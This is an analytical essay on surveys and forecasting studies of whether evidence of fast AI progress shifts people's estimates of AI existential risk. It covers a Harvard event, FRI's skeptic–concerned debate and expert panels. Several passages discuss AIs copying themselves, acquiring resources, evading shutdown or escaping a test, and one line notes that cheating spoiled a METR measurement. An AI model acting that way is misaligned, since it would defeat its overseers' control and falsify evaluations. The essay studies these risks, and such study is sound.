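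Popular messages about jobs don't always produce political results, as Menon and Zhang's experiment showed. Similarly, people in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

They suggest that exponential growth bias is one reason people dismiss warnings such as *AI 2027*. That is plausible, but they didn't measure the bias. They could have checked whether people who are good at extending an exponential trend found the messages about existential risk more compelling. Judging by the experts Field studied, some of these people would not have.

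### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the largest shifts in views for a live audience. In March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who works on science education at Harvard, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions.

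Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

The paper's summary reports a larger change, a rise in the median from 50% to 70%. Attendees chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a small shift in the audience was enough to move the median up one range, or 20 points. The 6-point rise in the average is a better guide to how much opinion changed.

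The results varied a lot with how much people said they already knew about the arguments:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern makes sense, since people who had already read a lot about AI risk probably heard little new from Soares. But the groups are small, and the fall among experts comes from two people. Attendees also rated their prior familiarity after the event, so the hour of discussion could have affected their ratings.

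The event had no control group, and the speaker helped write the paper about how persuasive it had been. The polling was anonymous, which makes it less likely that people exaggerated to please him. A bigger worry is that forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because they were unconvinced.

The audience was also unusual. These people chose to spend an evening on a book whose title is about everyone dying, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% on a similar question, though without the assumption that companies would be largely unimpeded. Even the newcomers at Harvard were therefore much more worried than most AI researchers had been.

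### Experts are not the same as skeptics

The self-described experts in the bottom row of the Harvard table gave estimates before the event that were about as high as everyone else's. They knew the arguments, and many of them presumably agreed. The table shows that newcomers are easier to persuade than people who know the subject, but it provides very little evidence about skeptics who know the subject.

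At Harvard, people's first estimates didn't significantly predict whether they would change them. This hints that a low estimate may not be much of an obstacle to persuasion if the person hasn't heard the arguments before, although hardly anyone with a settled objection is likely to have attended.

Field suggests, more hopefully, that many people are skeptical because they don't know the literature. About 63% of the experts in the survey knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think people overstate the risk of catastrophe.

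The correlation was weak, though, at −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it, and about 9% of the participants were AI safety researchers, who know these terms from their work. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, Field's passages should have helped, but they barely changed anyone's views. Unfamiliarity also can't explain the skepticism of critics such as Thorstad, who has written detailed replies to the arguments.

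The general public isn't a good stand-in for skeptics of AI risk, because the typical person is already a little uneasy about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews earlier surveys and finds that people consistently report more concern than excitement about it. Nyhan and Reifler chose Republicans for their temperature graph study because of that group's doubts about global warming, but none of the researchers who tested AI messages specifically recruited people who doubted AI risk.

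Even if committed skeptics had taken part, the surveys might not have detected changes in their views. The lowest option on the Harvard survey was "under 5%", so a skeptic whose estimate rose fortyfold during the event, from 0.1% to 4%, would have ticked the same box twice. In the other polls, someone whose estimate doubled from 0.5% to 1% would have barely changed the averages. To detect such changes, researchers would have to let people give very small probabilities, then compare the answers by ratio instead of by percentage points.

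## Skeptics and worried experts in an eight-week debate

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict events, recruited skeptics of AI risk, let them give tiny probabilities, and had them argue with worried experts for eight weeks. Participants said which developments in AI would change their minds, but the project didn't test whether a chart would.

### A tournament in which neither side moved

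The project followed FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Hadshar counts 169 forecasters, made up of 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views.

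The two sides disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Their forecasts for the next few years were much closer. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030.

Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and that a few months of discussing them in between other questions was not enough. Another critic complained that none of the experts had substantial knowledge of machine learning. FRI designed its follow-up partly to test these criticisms.

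### Eighty hours of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran the follow-up in April and May 2023 and describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They chose 11 skeptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The 11 members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

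Psychologists call this format an adversarial collaboration. Opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, summarized that person's position and looked for questions that might help settle the dispute. The skeptics also received a reading list on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the debate, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

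Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Average at start | Average at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
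| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer, but little of this was due to persuasion. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, and the skeptics' average fell. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, a large advance, and the reaction to it left these participants less worried. A steep graph might reassure some worried readers in the same way, if they see governments responding to it.

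Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result very well either. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their summaries of the opposing case mostly matched what their opponents wrote. Several skeptics named the speed of progress as one of the strongest reasons for concern. One wrote that AI had recently improved much faster than expected and that there was reason to expect this to continue. Another wrote that "exponential growth is hard to model".

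These skeptics had heard the argument from the trend, could state it, and thought it was among their opponents' best. Their median estimate still ended at 0.12%. Some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them, and a person can summarize an argument without appreciating how strong it is. But it seems unlikely that these skeptics just needed a clearer explanation of exponential growth.

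### How to score a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger question. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 candidates, most of them about events that might happen by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of these questions and about an hour on each of four.

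For each question, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely catastrophe would be if it was. The researchers then worked out the estimate for a no, because a consistent forecaster's numbers have to satisfy

P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe if no)

Their example is an imaginary forecaster called Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if they did. That possibility accounts for 0.35 × 28%, or 9.8 percentage points of her 20%. The other 10.2 points must come from the 65% chance that they don't, so her estimate in that case must be 10.2 / 0.65, or about 15.7%.

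A question's score is how much its answer would reduce Alice's uncertainty about catastrophe, on average. The researchers compare this with how much she would learn if she were told for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. Alice's question scores about 2% of that amount, roughly the same as the questions the concerned group found most informative.

A question gets a high score only if its answer is both uncertain and important. The median skeptic would have raised their estimate of AI risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. But skeptics gave this only about a 0.2% chance, so the question scored very low.

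The researchers also paired each skeptic with each concerned participant, which made 121 pairs, and calculated how far apart the views of each pair would be, on average, once they knew the answer to a question. The answer can move a pair further apart or closer together.

### The question that would close the gap most

The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could effectively plan how to copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. For 49 of the 121 pairs, the answer would reduce disagreement more than the answer to any other question due to resolve by 2030. The next most useful question was best for only seven pairs.

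The pair with the median score was a skeptic and a concerned participant to whom the researchers gave the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake's estimate of catastrophe | Yael's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Evaluators do not find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these into a single probability of about 22%. Weighting the last two rows of the table by 22% and 78% gives an average gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues used, the gap shrank by 5.35%, the source of their headline figure of about 5%.

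If evaluators found something alarming, the gap between Yael and Blake would widen, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake, the skeptic, would hardly change. The gap would narrow if 2030 arrived without such a finding and Yael became a little less worried.

Yael doesn't expect her estimate to fall on average, because her two possible estimates, weighted by her own 31.5% forecast of the finding, average to the 22.9% she started with. The average gap shrinks only because the calculation mixes her forecast with Blake's lower one. The 5% therefore depends partly on the skeptics being right about what evaluators will find.

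Low starting estimates also limit how much people can expect any question to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already averages out to 0.1%, even if the estimate would otherwise fall to zero. A low score for the skeptics is therefore not a sign of stubbornness, since people who are nearly sure of something expect to stay nearly sure, whether or not they are right.

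### Better AI by 2030 would barely have moved the skeptics

If the two groups disagreed about risk because they expected different things from AI in the next few years, they should have given very different forecasts for 2030, and learning the answers should have brought their views on risk much closer together. The table compares some questions about what AI would do by 2030 with the question about METR. Each figure is a median, so the figures in a row can come from different people.

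| Will this happen by 2030? | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Skeptics' estimate of catastrophe if yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question on AI coding | 65% | 70% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| The question on AI solving new mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| AI alone writes five review articles in good journals and five top-ten apps | 20% | 5% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software without being asked | 10% | 2% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
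| Evaluators find the abilities in the METR question | 25% | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |

The skeptics expected slightly more AI progress in coding and mathematics than the concerned group did, but they didn't think it had much bearing on the risk of catastrophe. Even the milestones that surprised them would have raised their estimate of that risk to only about 0.2%, a hundredth of the concerned group's final median. Whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year, which people often treat as a sign of powerful AI, made no difference to the median member's estimate in either group.

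The two groups also made similar forecasts of how capable AI would be by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If a graph made the median skeptic certain of this but changed none of their other beliefs, their risk estimate would rise from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

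This is strong evidence against the idea that these particular skeptics needed to see a better forecast of AI's abilities over the next few years. It is weaker evidence about trends, because a trend is a long series of events and Rosenberg and colleagues asked about one event at a time. They say they don't know how people would react if several surprising events all happened. A skeptic unmoved by one milestone might take more notice if AI reached all of them early.

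The skeptics' estimates of AI risk were more sensitive to one question about the speed of progress than to those about milestones. The question was whether the computing needed to match the best AI results in some major field would fall a hundredfold within a month, which both groups treated as a sign that AI was improving itself. A yes would have tripled the median skeptic's estimate, to 0.3%. A sudden acceleration might therefore have moved the skeptics more than steady growth, though still not by much.

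### What they still disagreed about

Some of the remaining disagreement was about how fast AI would progress, but over a much longer period than any current chart covers. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

The skeptics expected AI to beat people at nearly all mental work by 2100, followed by a wait of another 350 years. They explained that the last few percent of tasks might take very long, as they have with self-driving cars, and that power over the physical world requires robots, which improve more slowly. They also thought people might choose not to deploy powerful AI, or might find it too expensive. Their median probability for this by 2100 was about 20%, compared with 4% in the concerned group. A benchmark of software tasks can't test most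 of these claims.

The groups also disagreed about what goals AI systems would have. Concerned participants argued that a very capable AI would probably develop goals that made killing people useful, or at least an acceptable side effect, because almost any goal requires resources that people are using. Skeptics accepted that such goals were possible, but saw them as a small part of a huge range and thought nobody had shown they were likely. Some expected AI trained on human data to pick up human values.

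Many skeptics also stressed how hard it is to kill everyone, including people in remote places. This explains some of the gap, but not most. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the skeptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%.

The two groups also disagreed about how society would respond. Skeptics expected people to notice dangerous behavior early and stop it. Concerned participants thought competition would push AI companies to take risks, and that nobody yet knew how to make very capable systems safe.

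A difference in how people reason lay behind these disputes. Skeptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, so five steps at 50% each give about a 3% chance of extinction. Concerned participants tended to do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive, so five steps at 80% each give only about a 33% chance of survival. Neither calculation contains an error, so much of the gap between the estimates comes from which list a person writes.

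The two groups also started from different precedents. The skeptics looked at a long record in which the world usually changed slowly and technologies arrived late. The concerned group looked at what happened to large mammals when humans appeared, and was more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps. A graph of AI progress can't show which precedent applies. A skeptic of this kind weighs a few years of steep growth against centuries of slower change, and is in a sense also extrapolating, but from a longer and flatter trend.

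The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The concerned group's median probability that at least one of these would happen was 40%, and the skeptics' was 30%. But the concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs over the whole period.

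Several skeptics also objected to the idea that they weren't worried. One said "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity the same way they would to a 25% chance. People like this might support much of what the concerned group wants without changing their forecasts, and a campaign to raise those forecasts first would waste time.

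### Demonstrations and trends as evidence

Theoretical arguments mostly failed to persuade the skeptics, but the skeptics told Rosenberg and colleagues that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. A positive answer to the METR question would have raised the median skeptic's estimate tenfold, far more than any of the coding or mathematics milestones. This makes sense because an AI that acquires resources and resists being switched off is evidence about whether people can control it, while a better score on a coding test only shows that it is more capable.

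But a tenfold increase takes the median skeptic only from 0.1% to 1%, which is still a twentieth of the concerned group's final median. Blake would have moved by 0.02 percentage points, as the earlier table shows.

People can also dispute what a demonstration means. One skeptic gave a list of reasons why a positive finding from METR might not be a path to disaster:

- An AI might have all three abilities, but only barely.
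- It might be able to do these things without any AI having done them outside a test.
- It might do them without harming anyone.
- The finding would probably make people work harder on safety.
- The AI might still be unable to improve itself.

These are reasonable points, and some members of the concerned group agreed with part of the list. One said a positive finding would leave them a bit less worried, because it would mean evaluators were good enough to catch the problem by 2030.

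The three criteria are also harder to apply than they look. An AI might avoid being switched off by renting servers from several cloud companies, so that one copy survives when another goes down, or it might have to do something much harder, such as breaking into guarded data centers. If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, that would be alarming, and it would show that the agent could obtain resources it was not supposed to have. But METR would still have to establish that the agent could copy itself, keep the copies running and survive a determined attempt to shut it down. Someone who expected AI to be dangerous would probably count such an incident as confirmation, while a skeptic could point out that people noticed and stopped it.

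People also probably don't know what would change their minds. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but several later lowered their estimates because of policy news. They were also asked how their estimates would change if AI killed people in two escalating incidents. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. When the researchers asked again and gave them an hour, the median was 17%, below their starting estimate. These reversals are a reason for some caution about a skeptic's promise to update after a demonstration.

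### Whose change of mind would count

The most informative question for the skeptics was whether other superforecasters would become worried. If the median superforecaster in 2030 put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, the median skeptic's estimate would rise to 1%. For the concerned group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, would say their estimate of the risk had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%.

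Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their estimates at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think members of each group probably assume that if people who reason as they do have changed their minds, there must be new evidence that would convince them too. The researchers doubt that people are simply deferring to their own side.

A well-known AI safety researcher's endorsement of an AI chart will carry weight with readers who already respect that field, but probably very little with skeptics like these. A superforecaster who had moved from 0.1% to 5% would be much more persuasive to them, provided the forecaster could explain what had changed.

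### How far the result reaches

The sample was small and unusual. FRI selected 22 people because they disagreed strongly and argued politely, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters. A computer scientist who has spent years publishing criticism of AI hype might respond differently. Opinions also varied widely within each group, and many of the differences between the questions' scores could have been due to chance.

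The skeptics also put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned group and had the extra reading and sessions with experts, so the project was a better test of whether worried people can persuade skeptics than of the reverse.

The result is also limited by its timing, because the debate ended almost two years before METR published its time-horizon chart. The progress the skeptics had seen by the end of the debate consisted mostly of test scores and GPT-4. The result can't show how they would have responded to several more years of regular growth, and some forecasters have since revised their views.

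Failing to convert an opponent is also fairly normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their critics whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could run new studies together, while FRI's participants had only each other's arguments and the news.

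Most of the questions will have answers by 2030, and those answers should show which group better predicted the near future of AI. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust that group's predictions about 2100. Most research on forecasting accuracy covers predictions of up to two years, and there is no evidence that anybody can predict technology accurately eighty years ahead.

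## Forecasters who revised their views in 2025 and 2026

Two years after that debate, FRI began surveying a much larger group about AI roughly once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of leading AI companies. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public also answer questions. Narayanan co-wrote the paper, so not everyone behind the project is worried about AI risk.

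FRI asked the panel one of its questions twice, about nine months apart, while AI was improving quickly. Nobody tried to persuade the participants in between, so their answers give some idea of what informed people conclude from watching the trend continue.

### From credit cards to the rise of humans

The repeated question was how important AI will have become by 2040. Participants answered using the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level scale devised by the writer and forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at Level 10.

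Participants said how likely AI was to reach each level, which gives an expected level for each person. Someone who gives 50% to Level 8 and 50% to Level 9 has an expected level of 8.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times:

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, April–May 2026 | Change |
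|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters revised their estimates most, and the gap between their estimates and the experts' halved. The public, whose estimates were the lowest to begin with, hardly changed theirs.

These changes are small. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If those shares refer to the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, about 40 people rose by that much and about 29 fell, a difference that chance could easily produce. People also tend to give slightly different numbers when asked the same thing twice, as the AI Impacts poll showed.

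Changes in the levels people thought most likely are better evidence of a real shift. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025, but by spring 2026 they too most often chose "technology of the century".

Most of this movement seems to have been towards Level 8 and not beyond it. In the first survey, Murphy and colleagues found that experts gave a 32% chance that AI would be at least a technology of the millennium. In the spring of 2026, experts gave this a 35% chance, with 24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10. So nine months of rapid progress mainly persuaded some people who had compared AI to credit cards to compare it to electricity instead, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

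### A forecast for December that was nearly out of date in May

In the same survey, FRI asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that an AI completes four times out of five. The record was about 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for December and close to the other two medians.

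The forecasts had a reasonable basis. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is what METR first estimated for the long-run trend in 50% horizons. A four-month doubling time would have given about 6.4 hours. The median expert therefore expected rapid exponential growth, but at the older rate rather than the faster one that METR and others had measured more recently. The result from one new model isn't enough to tell which rate will last.

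The panel's longer forecasts are harder to reconcile with the chart. Participants also forecast when an AI would first reach 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow from 1.5 hours to 8 in about 17 months, reaching that length in September 2027.

The experts' two medians imply that the horizon would slightly more than double in eight months and then take roughly three years to double again. The public's imply that the next doubling would take more than seven years. A group's two medians may come from different people, and some participants may have read "eight hours or more" as requiring much longer tasks. Still, most of the panel seem to have expected the trend to continue for a few months and then flatten, which is how people usually extend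 a rising trend.

Later tests have not produced a clear figure to compare with these forecasts. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but cheating spoiled the measurement. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five other tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The panel's medians will probably turn out too low, because the chart already showed 3.1 hours in May.

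### The people who moved most were also the most optimistic

The impact scale measures how much AI will matter, not whether its effects will be good, so an AI that cured most diseases and an AI that killed most people could both reach Level 10. When FRI asked separately about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public.

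The superforecasters had raised their estimates the most, but they were also the most optimistic group. The public expected the least from AI and was the least optimistic. This suggests that accepting rapid progress and fearing it are separate judgments, and that coming to see AI as more important does not generally make people fear it.

But the survey can't prove this, because the three groups differ in many ways besides their views on progress, and superforecasters may just be more optimistic people. FRI has reported answers to the question about positive effects from only one survey, so nobody can tell whether superforecasters became more or less hopeful as their estimates of AI's importance rose. FRI could partly test this by checking whether the people who raised their estimates most were more or less hopeful than the rest of their group.

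The change would be even harder to attribute to charts. There was no control group, and in those nine months participants could try new models, read about AI companies' revenue and watch colleagues change how they worked. FRI also includes a recent figure with some of its questions, such as the 1.5 hours in the question about time horizons. To isolate the effect of a graph, FRI could show METR's chart to a random half of the panel before asking about importance and risk.

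Someone who expects great benefits with 90% probability and a catastrophe with 10% can reasonably answer that AI's effect will probably be "positive overall". The panel's next survey, from May and June 2026, shows that many participants did expect serious harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%, although the superforecasters were the most hopeful of the three groups about AI's overall effect.

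That survey also counts against separating speed and danger too sharply. FRI asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The answers depended on how fast AI had progressed by 2030:

| Catastrophe caused by AI | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

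In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt.

A graph could therefore substantially change the risk estimate of someone with the median expert's views. Suppose this person gives a 20% chance to rapid progress and an 80% chance to slow progress, ignoring anything in between. With a 10% risk by 2100 under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress, their overall estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If a graph raised the 20% to 60%, the estimate would rise to 6.8%. In the first survey, the average expert gave only a 23% chance that the panel would judge in 2030 that progress had been rapid, so there is room for such a shift.

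The skeptics in the 2023 debate reacted much less to the idea of better AI, but FRI asked them about a far worse outcome and about milestones far short of the rapid scenario. METR's chart covers software tasks, so it can't show that the rapid scenario, which also includes physical tasks, is coming. Even in the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 90% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe this century.

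The panel also expected greater benefits if AI progresses rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) reports on the next survey, from June and July, which did not repeat the question about importance. The median expert forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. Life expectancy in the United States would reach 95 years by 2100 in the rapid scenario and 85 in the slow one. Someone convinced that AI will progress rapidly therefore has reason to expect both more good and more harm.

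### Forecasters who were wrong about the olympiad

Superforecasters had good reason to revise their views, because many had been badly wrong about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scores forecasts on 38 now-resolved questions from the 2022 tournament. Four of these questions were about AI's results on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

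| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad result came ten years earlier than the median superforecaster had expected. Experts did better but were also surprised.

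Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and both greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, so neither was too cautious about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Neither did the participants' median forecast, although it was much more accurate than the typical individual.

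Over two or three years, extending the line on a graph predicted outcomes at least as well as careful thought by people with strong forecasting records. This is some of the best evidence for people who argue from graphs. But many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favors extending the line, and the result is not evidence about trends that run for decades.

Some forecasts of AI since then have been about right. Epoch AI looked at a different group's forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 and found the medians close on two tests, FrontierMath and RE-Bench. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. The panel's experts did worse on a hard coding test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that their median forecast for 2026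 was 14%, and that GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

There is little direct evidence on whether such misses made anyone more worried. FRI compared the 2022 participants' accuracy with the risk estimates they had given at the time, not with new ones. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that people who forecast the next three years well were about as worried about the rest of the century as people who forecast them badly. Since accuracy here covered energy and weapons as well as AI, there could still be a link between risk estimates and accuracy on AI in particular.

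The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress make their low estimates of AI risk less credible to the extent that those estimates rested on doubts about progress. But in the 2023 debate, the skeptics mostly gave other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone, which the olympiad result didn't test. A superforecaster could admit the mistake and upgrade AI from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century" without changing their estimate of extinction risk.

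A surprising advance in AI should matter more when the new ability is itself dangerous. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had crossed a biosecurity threshold early that year, although most experts in one of its studies had not expected this before 2030. Forecasters put the risk of an epidemic two to five times higher if AI had reached that threshold. They were predicting how they would revise their own estimates, which people are not very good at.

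### What experts would infer from faster AI research

METR and FRI tested the link between speed and danger more directly in a small 2025 pilot study, described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. They asked 10 superforecasters and 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting how likely AI progress was to become three times faster, and what would follow if it did.

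They measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in methods. If a new model uses twice as much computing power, and its methods need only half as much power for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

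The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Evidence about what AI can do would therefore have resolved most of the two groups' disagreement about speed, almost entirely by changing the views of the more skeptical superforecasters.

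It would not have settled their disagreement about consequences. The researchers asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, so a large gap remained. If such an acceleration doubled everyone's estimate, for example, an expert would go from 18% to 36% and a superforecaster from 0.5% to 1%.

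The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events even if research did speed up. There were only 18 participants, and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so the exact medians don't mean much. But the gap between the groups is so large, and so similar to the one in the 2023 debate, that it is unlikely to be due to who happened to take part.

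One of the hypothetical results, that AI had beaten human experts on RE-Bench (a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day), barely affected anyone's forecast of acceleration. Many participants already expected this by 2027, so they would have learned little from it.
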